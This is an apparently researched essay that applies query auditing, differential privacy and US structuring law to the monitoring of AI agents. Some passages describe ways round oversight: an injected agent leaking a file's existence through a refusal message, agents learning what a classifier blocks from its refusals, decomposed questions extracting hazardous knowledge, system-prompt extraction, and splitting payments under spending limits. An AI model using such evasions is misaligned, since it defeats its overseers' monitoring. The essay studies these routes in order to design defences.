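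For sums of unrestricted numbers, keeping refusals from leaking information requires no extra restrictions. Audit Expert decides whether to refuse a query without using the salaries, so it is already simulatable, as are limits on group size and overlap. In *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) also found that auditing sums on large databases need not cause many refusals.

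Xiong explains that adding random refusals to hide the informative ones doesn't stop the leak. The auditor would also have to remember which queries it had refused at random and recognise them when reworded. Otherwise, the user could ask again.

A refusal may also reveal values only when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, every value is between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from learning any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values, so the user can infer that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The auditor then releases the sum of the second and third values, which is 50. The second value therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. An auditor that records only its answers would miss this, because it wouldn't account for what the refusal revealed. Lu, Vaidya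 and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, propose calculating everything that each refusal reveals and including it when auditing later queries.

### Users who pool their answers

An auditor usually keeps a separate history for each user. Suppose one person asks for the statistics department's salary totals for professors and for men, and a colleague asks for the total for the whole department. Neither can work out a salary alone, so the auditor answers all three queries, but together they can calculate every salary. Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing was practical partly for this reason. In *OLAP Means On-Line Anti-Privacy*, a study of large business databases, Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia (2003) write that colluding users can easily subvert any control of this kind.

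The auditor could treat all users as one person and keep a single history, but the users would then share a fixed allowance of new totals. Each total that nobody could have calculated from earlier ones adds an independent equation, and 12 independent equations reveal all 12 salaries at the college. The college's database can therefore only ever release at most 11 such totals to all users combined. A hospital database with 10,000 patients could release at most 9,999, and 100 researchers who each asked for ten new totals a day would reach that limit in ten days. After that, they could get only answers that someone could already calculate, at least until new patients arrived. The first users to ask would also determine what everyone else could learn, and one busy or malicious user could use most of the allowance.

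One person can also question several sources. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested this on AI agents. Each agent held a table that was harmless by itself, such as one matching customer numbers to names or one matching them to products. By questioning several agents, an adversary could put together private facts that no single agent had. Checking a complete history of one agent's answers wouldn't have prevented this, because no agent had enough information to recognise the combination.

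### Memory and refusals in agents

Query auditing suggests that a monitor needs to remember what an agent has already done, and a study of agents provides direct evidence for this. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) used a language model to judge the actions in a trace, and flagged the trace if the model labelled one action malicious or three different actions suspicious. This rule caught 81.5% of harmful traces and raised false alarms on 11.8% of harmless ones. Without the count of suspicious actions, detection fell to 61.7% and false alarms to 7.4%. In a version that examined only selected actions, adding the count raised detection from 63.0% to 72.8% and false alarms from 4.4% to 5.9%.

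The 81.5% is a little high because the company providing the model sometimes blocked the monitor's own requests, and the experiment counted those blocks as detections. Without them, the rate could be as low as 64.2%. More importantly, counting suspicions is a much weaker use of history than Audit Expert's. Audit Expert can refuse a query that looks innocent because of what it would add to earlier answers, whereas a count increases only when the model flags an action as suspicious.

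Agents also see refusals and act on them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent tries a different approach when an action is blocked, and repeated blocks eventually trigger a prompt to the user. Retrying lets the agent finish a task after one wrong step, but the refusals also give it information about what the monitor blocks.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes how an agent could leak what it learns from a refusal. The agent follows planted instructions and tries to read a protected file. The system blocks the attempt with the message "permission denied" instead of "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. The agent then emails this fact to someone outside. The email contains nothing from the file, so a monitor that follows data from one successful action to the next finds no connection between the email and the file. A monitor that also recorded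 refusals could at least detect that the email followed a blocked attempt to read the file it mentions.

Simulatable auditing suggests fixing this example by giving the same reply whether or not the file exists. More generally, a monitor's refusals can't reveal hidden data if the monitor bases its decisions only on information the agent already has. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code comes close to this, because it doesn't read what the agent's tools return. This argument comes from database theory and hasn't been tested on agents.

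Simulatable auditing assumes that the user already knows the rule for refusing queries, so a refusal reveals nothing about that rule. But an agent doesn't know exactly what a classifier will refuse, and each refusal can help it find out. Keeping the reasons for refusals vague would slow this down but also make it harder for an honest agent to correct a mistake.

### Outside knowledge and open-ended actions

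Like the overlap limits, Audit Expert suits an agent that only requests totals from a database, but not one that also sends messages, edits files and runs programs. Exact auditing is already computationally hard for yes-or-no counts and for sums mixed with maximums, even though every such query has a precise meaning, and agents mix many more types of action. Operators can make auditing easier by giving an agent fewer and simpler tools, much as restricting users to ranges made sums easier to audit, but the agent can then do less.

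Outside knowledge was less of a concern when Chin and Ozsoyoglu wrote. Adam and Wortmann, citing Denning, thought databases might be safer than the theory implied, because an attacker had to know exactly which people each query covered and few users did. An agent that can search the web, or that learned about the people during training, may be able to supply that information itself. This argument suggests that a practical obstacle to these attacks is now weaker.

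*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* represents what the user knows as probabilities. It considers a rule under which the auditor refuses a query if the answer would lead the user to assign a probability above 0.15 to the true value of a secret, such as someone's age. Since a refusal based on the true age could reveal it, the auditor checks the rule for every possible age and refuses if any of them would break it. This works when the secret has a short list of possible values and the auditor can estimate the user's initial beliefs. For an agent with access to a company's mailbox, the operator would first have to list the possible secrets and estimate what the agent, or whoever receives its messages, already knows about each.

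## Noisy answers and privacy budgets

A database can also answer every query but add a random error, which statisticians call noise, to each answer. Subtracting one salary total from another then no longer gives Dodd's exact salary, and the totals stay useful as long as the noise is small relative to the totals.

If the database adds new noise to each answer, a user can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the typical error to a tenth. The database could give the same noisy answer each time a query is repeated, but a user can reword the query, or ask about many overlapping groups that all include Dodd. So a designer needs to know how much noise is enough for a given number of queries. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that noise below a certain level is too little to protect the data.

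### Reconstructing a database from noisy counts

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database that holds, for each person, some details the attacker already knows and one secret yes-or-no value, such as whether the person has a disease. The attacker asks how many people with certain details have the disease. No query can name a person, and every answer is slightly wrong.

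Suppose there are 100 patients and each answer is off by at most 5. The attacker asks how many patients are ill in every possible group, then looks for any list of 100 diagnoses that fits all the answers to within 5. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Any list that fits must be right about at least 80 patients. If it were wrong about more than 20, it would show either more than 10 ill patients as healthy or more than 10 healthy patients as ill. The list's count for that group would then differ from the true count by more than 10. But the attacker asked about that group, and both counts are within 5 of the database's answer, so they can't differ by more than 10.

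In general, if every answer is within *E* of the truth, the list is wrong about at most 4*E* people. The attack is impractically slow, because 100 patients form about 10³⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim also gave a fast version, which needs more accurate answers. The attacker asks about randomly chosen groups, and the number of queries only has to grow in proportion to the number of records, *n*. A computer then uses linear programming, a standard and quick method, to find a number between 0 and 1 for each person that is consistent with all the answers, instead of trying every list. It then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

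The square root of *n* appears because mistakes partly cancel. Suppose the attacker's list is wrong about *m* people. In a random group, some of the wrong yeses offset some of the wrong noes, but they rarely cancel completely. Over many random groups, the count on the list will differ from the true count by at least about √*m*. Both counts are within *E* of the published answer, so they can't differ by more than 2*E*, and *m* is therefore at most on the order of *E*². With 10,000 records and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at most 100 people wrong, up to a constant factor, and the rest right. Once the errors reach about √*n*, here 100, the bound no longer guarantees the attacker anything.

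Noise above √*n* isn't always safe, though. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues point out that a database could pick half of its records at random and answer every query from those, scaled up. The answers would have errors of around √*n* or more, and nobody could reconstruct 75% of the full database, because half of the secrets would not affect any answer. But the people in the chosen half would have no protection.

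### The attack on Diffix

Privacy laws often require protection only against means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so a company can dismiss a theorem like this as theoretical. To counter that objection, Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked Diffix, Aircloak's commercial system. Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks between December 2017 and May 2018. Diffix let analysts ask an unlimited number of counting queries, but it added noise to each answer, suppressed small counts and prohibited many kinds of query, including any that used "or". Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had found Diffix's anonymity good enough for European law.

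Cohen and Nissim attacked a real table of 827 loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. Diffix added more noise for each condition in a query, which made random groups hard to specify. Cohen and Nissim used arithmetic on the client number to pick out a nearly random group with a single condition, so the noise in their queries had a standard deviation of 4. They ran 3,500 queries on each of four ranges of client numbers, which contained between 73 and 142 loans, and recovered every loan's status without a mistake. The square roots of 73 and 142 are about 8.5 and 12, so the noise was well below the level at which the theorem is no longer useful to an attacker.

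They used more queries than they needed. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. A laptop solved each simulated problem in under four seconds.

Aircloak said it had fixed the weakness. According to Cohen and Nissim, the fix consisted of new restrictions on the query language, which they had not examined when they published. A different attack correctly inferred the secret values of about 90% of users, and the company proposed to counter it by removing conditions that had little effect on a query's result. Gadotti and Rocher objected in *When the Signal is in the Noise* that this left the core weakness in place and might add a new one. The system would have to look at the data to decide which conditions to remove, so the removal might leak information in the same way as an auditor's refusal. Restrictions like these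 block a known method of querying, but an unlimited number of accurate answers still eventually gives the data away.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a different standard in 2006. A method of answering queries is differentially private if changing any one person's record makes little difference to the probability of any answer. In symbols,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*].

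Here *M* is the method, including its noise; *D* and *D*′ are any two databases that differ in one person's record; and *S* is any set of possible answers. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5%, because *e*^0.1 is about 1.105.

The usual method for a count adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, and sets the average size of the error to 1/ε. This much noise is enough because one person can change a count by at most 1.

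Losses add up across answers. If the probability of each of two answers can change by a factor of at most *e*^0.1, the probability of the pair can change by a factor of at most *e*^0.1 × *e*^0.1 = *e*^0.2, as long as the database draws fresh noise for each answer. So 50 answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 5. A privacy budget is a cap on this total.

| Privacy loss per count | Average error in each count | Total loss after 50 counts | Largest change in the probability of any set of 50 answers |
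|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 148 times |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times |

A total of 5 is a weak guarantee. Suppose a user knows everyone's diagnosis except one patient's, and puts the chance that she is ill at 10%. A single answer at 0.1 can raise this to 10.9% at most. Fifty of them could in principle raise it to 94%. (More careful accounting gives a somewhat lower total. If the guarantee may fail with a probability of about one in 100,000, the 50 answers cost about 3.9 instead of 5.)

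The budget solves the problem of combined queries without anyone having to guess a query's purpose. The amount the database deducts for an answer depends only on how it produces that answer, so the same count uses the same amount whether a medical researcher or a snoop asks for it. The guarantee holds even if queries overlap, a user chooses each one after seeing the last answer, or several users pool what they learned, provided that the database deducts all their queries from one budget. Outside knowledge doesn't break the guarantee either, since it protects the patient in the example from someone who already knows everything about everyone else. When the budget runs out, the database stops answering. If every answer uses the same amount, users learn nothing about the data from this refusal, because it depends only on how many answers the database has given.

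This protection also restricts honest users. Their queries use up the budget as fast as anyone's, and the noise makes small databases nearly useless. The highest salary at the invented college is $25K, so one person can change a total by up to that amount. Releasing a total at a privacy loss of 0.1 then requires an average error of $250K, which is more than the whole payroll of $194K. For an employer with 100,000 people on similar pay, the same error would be less than 0.02% of the payroll.

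### The US census

The Census Bureau publishes statistics about very small areas, and US law makes it a crime to publish anything that identifies what a particular person reported. From 1990 the Bureau relied partly on swapping, which exchanges details between records. In 2018 it carried out a large reconstruction attack of its own. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues say this is why the Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, and Cohen and Nissim write that the Bureau had realised its traditional methods might be vulnerable to such attacks.

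Critics objected that the Bureau was publishing figures it knew to be wrong. The objection is strongest for small places, because an average error of 10 people hardly matters in a town of 50,000 but is a fifth of the population in a village of 50. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) now acknowledges concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), officials have also said that advanced methods erode trust because they are difficult to explain.

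The critics prevailed on June 4, 2026, when a Department of Commerce order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), banned noise from all new statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Census Bureau reads the ban as also covering swapping and synthetic data. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding figures or merging groups. They may withhold figures only as a last resort. The confidentiality law still applies in full.

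In the protest *An American privacy emergency*, which other leading researchers also signed, Dwork (2026) replies that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Dwork argues that statisticians invented noise methods because coarsening and withholding had failed for detailed local data, and that differential privacy gives the most accurate statistics currently known for any given level of protection. Dwork also attributes the order to political interest, which Bureau officials deny.

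One of Dwork's examples, which extends one by Nathan Goldschlag, shows how coarse totals can combine. With invented figures, a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company:

| Employees | Brewery | Bottling company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Total | 32 | 13 | 45 |

The agency hides the four figures for single businesses and publishes the totals. From the totals, a reader can tell only that the North Bend brewery has between 4 and 17 employees. But suppose the agency also publishes the total for publicly owned businesses, which is 20 and covers the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company. The reader can add that 20 to North Bend's 17 and subtract the 13 employees in bottling. That leaves 24, which is twice the number at the North Bend brewery, so the brewery has 12 employees. A rule requiring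 each total to cover at least two businesses would allow all of these totals. An agency that relies on coarsening can catch this by auditing its tables together, but it has no running total of how much it has revealed.

On August 4 the Census Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its main yearly survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, attributed the delay directly to the order. At a conference that month, officials confirmed that the Bureau would stop publishing entire data sets, according to attendees' notes quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). An official there said that small populations were the hardest to protect and suffered most from the protection. Results already published, including those of the 2020 census, stay as they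 are. The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish converting the American Community Survey by 2029. In October, Hardy (2026) warned in *Counted* of profound effects on how much census data the Bureau can share.

Nobody in this dispute has refuted the mathematics of the privacy budget. The formula defines what a given ε guarantees, but people decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for that guarantee, and they can change their minds.

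### A leakage cap for AI answers

Differential privacy protects facts about individuals in a database. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) extend this idea to dangerous knowledge that a user might extract from an AI model through a series of harmless-looking questions. They measure how much closer the answers bring the user to a forbidden conclusion, rather than judging whether each answer is acceptable.

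Let *p*₀ be the probability that the user gives to the forbidden answer beforehand, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

*p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for one from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*₁ makes the first count 100 times as much, which is sensible because only the first rise gives the user a usable answer. Leakages from different forbidden answers add up. Becoming more confident in a permitted answer adds no leakage.

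Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that a safety filter had flagged. The filter's flags were a poor indicator of how much had leaked. When one attacking model asked related, innocent-looking questions, the average leakage was 0.95 and the filter was triggered 0.34 times per attack. When the same model used a standard method of tricking the target model into answering the forbidden question itself, the average leakage was 0.43 and the filter was triggered 1.15 times per attack.

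A defence satisfies their cap if the expected leakage over *k* interactions is at most ε, whichever *k* questions the user asks and whatever the user believed at the start, within some specified collection of beliefs. Checking every set of *k* questions is impossible in practice, so they look for a limit on single answers that also limits the total. They assume that the user can open separate conversations and that the defence can't see one from another. If each answer leaks at most ε, then

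total leakage ≤ *k*ε + a term for dependence between the answers.

The second term is zero under certain conditions, for example if the answers are independent given the forbidden fact. Otherwise, it can account for all of the leakage. Suppose the secret is a single digit. One answer gives a random digit, and another gives the last digit of the sum of the secret and that random digit. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the secret, so *k*ε is zero, but anyone with both can subtract to recover it. Differential privacy avoids this by adding fresh noise to every answer and providing a guarantee that holds whatever else the user knows. An AI model's answers to related questions have no such guarantee.

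The proposed defence is a form of randomised response, adapted from a survey technique that lets people answer embarrassing questions with some deniability. The system returns the model's answer with probability *t*, and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. The value of *t* is ε divided by the most that any single unprotected answer could leak, capped at 1. Suppose an operator limits total leakage to 0.5 over ten interactions, the dependence term is zero, and the worst answer could leak 1. Each interaction may then leak 0.05, so *t* is 0.05 and the system returns the model's answer to one question in 20 on average.

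If empty replies are worthless, usefulness falls to the same fraction *t*, here 5%, wherever the system applies the defence. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any defence that meets the cap, an honest user can learn at most ε plus an allowance. The allowance is larger the more the user's question differs from the forbidden ones and the more the answer supports permitted conclusions. Under this bound, a person asking about sourdough loses little, but a vaccine researcher, whose questions resemble those of someone building a weapon, could lose a lot.

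Nobody could calculate *t* exactly for a general chatbot, since it depends on the worst question anyone might ask. Measuring leakage is more practical. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive how many queries an attacker needs when each reply reveals *I* bits about a hidden target, such as the secret instructions a developer has given to a model. If the target is one of *K* equally likely possibilities and the attacker accepts a failure rate of *f*, the minimum is

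((1 − *f*) × log₂ *K* − 1)/*I*.

With about a million possibilities (2²⁰) and a failure rate of 10%, an attacker needs at least 17/*I* queries, where *I* is the information gained per reply in bits. That is at least 34 queries at half a bit per reply, and at least 340 at a twentieth of a bit.

They also state a simpler bound, log₂(1/*f*)/*I*, for every kind of target. This can't be right for a yes-or-no fact that one reply reveals completely. Such a reply carries one bit, so the formula would require seven queries for a failure rate of 1%, even though one is enough.

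The experiments covered seven models and three kinds of attack, and the results fit the inverse relationship itself well. When the attacking program adjusted each query to the previous reply, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed. With fixed lists of queries the relationship disappeared, because the attacker wasn't using the leaked information. Adaptive attacks took about a thousand queries when only the answer was visible, about a hundred when the model also showed the probabilities of its words, and a few dozen when it showed its full reasoning. A provider can therefore slow attacks by hiding the probabilities and reasoning, and can use measurements like these to decide how many queries to allow.

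### Budgets for an agent's actions

A privacy budget works for an agent that needs only statistics. The operator can give the agent a tool that returns noisy totals and counts each one against the budget. DPSQL+, a system by Matsumoto and colleagues, does this for database queries. The agent can then combine the answers in any way.

Most other actions can't usefully be made noisy. Adding $10 at random to a supplier's payment creates an accounting error and protects nobody. Randomised response does no better. If a monitor allowed each deletion with 5% probability, an honest agent would fail at 19 of every 20 legitimate deletions on average, while an agent that tried the same harmful deletion 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding.

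Harm also has no agreed unit. Glukhov and colleagues can measure leakage because they specify the forbidden question and its answers in advance, and spending limits work because money already has a unit. An operator could invent a scale, with three points for opening the customer list and two for sending an external email, and stop the agent at ten. But the total would be accurate only if the harm of a combination of actions equaled the sum of their separate harms. One agent might reach the limit by sending five harmless external emails, while another opens the customer list, emails it to a competitor, and scores only five points.

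Even for confidential information, the standard guarantee may protect the wrong thing, because it limits what answers reveal about one record and a secret can appear in many. If 40 emails in a mailbox mention the same planned merger and each email counts as a record, a privacy loss limit of 0.1 per email allows a loss of up to 4 for the merger. The operator would have to know which emails concern the same secret and treat them as one record, which requires much of the judgement that the budget was supposed to make unnecessary.

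Finally, someone has to decide whose queries count against a budget. The Census Bureau can use a single budget because it publishes the same tables to everybody, but a company that runs an AI model answers millions of people separately. As with query auditing, one person can get around separate budgets by using several accounts or agents, while a shared budget lets strangers use up each other's allowance. Refilling the budget every day keeps the service running, but the guarantee then covers only one day at a time. For anyone who keeps the answers, a modest daily privacy loss of 0.5 adds up to more than 180 over a year.

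## The US law against structuring cash transactions

Cash is measured in dollars, so a bank can add up a customer's transactions without having to devise a scale for harm. US law still had to specify which transactions to add together, and how to deal with customers who arrange theirs so that no bank sees the total.

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Treasury rules under the act require banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. The Treasury could have required customers to report too, but it required only banks to do so, which later made it hard to prosecute customers for splitting transactions to avoid a report.

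A report doesn't stop the transaction or accuse anyone, but a customer who wants to avoid one can split an $18,000 deposit into two of $9,000. Some version of this is possible under any fixed threshold. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) describes a temporary order with a much lower threshold. Until March 2027, some money services businesses in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of between $1,000 and $10,000. A customer there would have to split $18,000 into at least 19 parts, which is more trouble but still possible. The order also requires reports on a great deal of ordinary business. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the Treasury is considering a higher national threshold, along with some allowance for how long a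 bank has known its customer. Customers could then avoid reports while making larger deposits.

### Two rules for the same deposits

*§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of the bank's US branches count as one institution. Cash paid in and cash taken out have separate totals. A weekend deposit counts towards the next business day, so deposits of $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday together require a report.

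Even this rule needs some judgement about who counts as one person. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank is aware of both deposits, it must add them up because the same person made them. The rule is less clear for linked companies. In another FinCEN example, a Mr. Smith is the main owner of three businesses and pays the staff of all three from one account. Whether such businesses count as one person depends on all the facts and circumstances.

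The aggregation rule applies whatever the customer's reason, but the offence of structuring depends on it. *31 USC 5324* prohibits structuring a transaction with one or more financial institutions for the purpose of evading the report, attempting to do so, or helping someone else do so. The parts can be of any size, on any number of days and at any number of banks. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

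A shop's deposits show how the two rules differ:

| Cash deposits | Reason for splitting | Report due under the aggregation rule? | Structuring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon, at two branches of one bank | The shop empties its till twice a day | Yes, if the bank knows of both | No |
| $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon, at two branches of one bank | To avoid a report | Yes, if the bank knows of both | Yes |
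| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, at one bank | To avoid a report | No | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day | To avoid a report | No | Yes |
| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, at one bank | The shop takes $9,000 a day | No | No |

Neither rule covers the last row, and the Senate committee that reported on the structuring law in 1986 meant to exclude such customers. Its report, which the U.S. Supreme Court quotes, says that someone could be liable for buying two $9,000 cashier's checks (checks a bank draws on its own funds) at two banks or on two days so that no bank has to report the cash. It says that someone who does the same for any other reason could not be liable, and neither could someone who splits $2,000 into four lots of $500, because the whole amount would not have needed a report.

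### The gap before 1986

Before 1986, no law specifically prohibited splitting cash transactions. Prosecutors relied, sometimes successfully, on general laws against concealing facts from the government and against causing someone else to commit an offence. In *Tobon-Builes* (1983), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had concealed about $185,200 by buying roughly 21 cashier's checks under various names, some of them false.

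Other courts found no crime. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a decision of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Boston, reviews several of these cases. In *Anzalone* (1985), the same court had overturned the conviction of a customer who bought three checks totaling $25,000 on one day and nine more totaling $75,000 on nine other days. The customer had no duty to report anything. The bank didn't have to report transactions that it didn't know the customer was structuring, so it had committed no crime that the customer could be guilty of helping with. In *Denemark* (1986), the defendant bought 14 checks of about $9,900 each from 14 institutions, none of which had to file a report.

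Every bank in *Denemark* applied the $10,000 rule correctly to the one transaction it saw, and nearly $140,000 went unreported.

Courts also disagreed about transactions on a single day. Some held that purchases at different branches of one bank were a single transaction. But in *Reinis* (1986), another court found that checks bought from one bank at different times of the day did not require a report.

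Congress passed a statute in 1986, effective January 1987, that made it an offence in itself for a customer to split transactions, whether or not any single transaction was reportable. At about the same time, the Treasury amended its rules to expressly require banks to add up a customer's transactions over a day.

### Ratzlaf's cashier's checks

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash and said he wanted no written report of the payment. The casino told him it couldn't accept more than $10,000 in cash without filing a report, but offered to take a cashier's check instead. It supplied a limousine and an employee to accompany him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought checks for $9,500, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife tried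 to buy two, but cancelled when told that this would require a report. He paid off $76,000 that day with eight checks.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the reports. His defence was that he hadn't known this was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that it didn't matter whether Ratzlaf had known, and the jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four.

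Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion held that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, because the penalty section applied only to people "willfully violating" the law. A separate section defining structuring already required that the person intended to evade the report, so "willfully" would add nothing if that intent were enough to convict. Appeals courts had also read "willfully" to require an intent to disobey the law when it applied to other reporting duties in the same part of the law.

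Ginsburg added that splitting cash is "not inevitably nefarious". A small trader might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The law has often tolerated splitting, too. An 1862 stamp duty charged two cents on checks of $20 or more, and in 1873 the court accepted that a person could lawfully write two $10 checks to avoid it.

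Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, and that anyone who sets out to evade a report already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions. He also rejected the comparison with tax. Avoiding some taxes is an accepted part of a system that uses thresholds to influence behaviour, but avoiding a cash report deprives the government of the information the report is meant to provide. He argued that a trader with legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits would not be trying to evade a report and so would need no extra protection. He warned that requiring proof that defendants knew the law would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible.

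The majority thought this was exaggerated, since a jury could infer what defendants knew from what they did. In the short run, Blackmun was closer to the truth. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, investigators generally hadn't collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. The decision also applied retroactively, and people already convicted began filing large numbers of petitions with the courts.

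Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from the structuring offence within nine months of the *Ratzlaf* decision, effective September 23, 1994. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, the government now has to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reporting requirement. In practice this includes proving that the defendant knew about the report, because nobody can aim to evade a report they don't know about. The government doesn't have to show that the defendant knew structuring was a crime or that the money came from one. In Ratzlaf's case, it never alleged that the cash had an unlawful source.

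The change left Ginsburg's trader open to prosecution. Her motive is fear of an audit, but her purpose is still to avoid a report. At the hearing, the government had accepted that she could be prosecuted unless some special exemption applied. She would have a defence only if she made two trips for some other reason, such as not wanting to carry so much cash at once, although her deposits would look identical in either case.

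### What the Bank of New England knew

Both rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, and a bank is made up of many people. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough handed a teller at the same Bank of New England branch two to four checks made out to cash. Each check was for less than $10,000, but each time he received more than $10,000 in one lump sum. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury demanded its records.

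The First Circuit rejected the bank's argument that each visit consisted of several small transactions. Treasury rules defined a cash transaction as a physical transfer of currency from one person to another, and the teller had handed over the cash in one motion. The number of checks was irrelevant, so the court didn't need an aggregation rule to find that the bank should have reported the transfers.

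The trial judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second employee another part and a third the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this could convict a company whose only fault was poor internal communication. The court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't be able to plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information.

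To convict a bank, the government had to prove wilfulness as well as knowledge. The jury could find wilfulness in the conduct of one employee or in the bank's "flagrant indifference" to its duties. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Employees had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was structuring. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, while McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted of every charge.

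Later courts have been wary of this reasoning. The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010) concerned a company that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. The company had certified that it had no conflicts of interest while working for businesses involved in that recycling. The trial judge told the jury to combine the knowledge of all the company's employees, and the company lost a judgment of about $6.5 million. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the fraud claims because the instruction allowed a jury to find that the company knowingly made false claims even if no employee knew about both the certification and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court saw no need to combine employees' innocent knowledge, since the False Claims Act already covered companies that deliberately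 or recklessly avoided learning the truth.

Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, distinguish pooled knowledge from pooled intent. Suppose one employee certifies that a company has no conflict of interest, and another knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. If their knowledge is pooled, the company knew that it had certified something and knew facts that made the certificate false. Pooling intent would add that the company meant to deceive, although neither employee did. Courts have sometimes accepted pooled knowledge but have generally rejected pooled intent. In 2015 a judge let an indictment of Pacific Gas and Electric stand after prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all employees together. At trial, however, the jury could find that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular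 employee had. In late 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that the department did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge.

Nyquist and colleagues, who are corporate defence lawyers, welcome this retreat and argue that the *Bank of New England* conviction really rested on the head teller's intent. They may be partly right, but the testimony about the "good customer" concerned only one occasion out of 31, and the First Circuit also relied on the staff's failure to ask questions about a customer they suspected.

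### Counting and purpose in agents

An operator could give an agent both kinds of rule. Under the purchasing policy that Kurady and colleagues describe, which has a daily limit of $250, a running total stops the third $90 purchase in a day whatever the agent's reason for making it. A rule against splitting purchases to avoid the limit would not stop that purchase if the office simply needed all three. That rule would apply if the agent wanted a $480 machine, found that it exceeded the limit, and paid in two instalments of $240 on consecutive days. The running total would allow both payments because each day's spending is within the limit.

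Operators can also add weekly and monthly totals, as Circle does for its wallets. US cash reporting has no weekly total. If it did, the shop that takes $9,000 a day would need a report every week. An operator concerned with spending rather than evasion may still want the longer totals, because slow overspending loses money even when nobody planned it, but these totals interrupt legitimate work more often. A rule based on purpose can't be avoided by waiting for a period to end, but someone has to determine the purpose.

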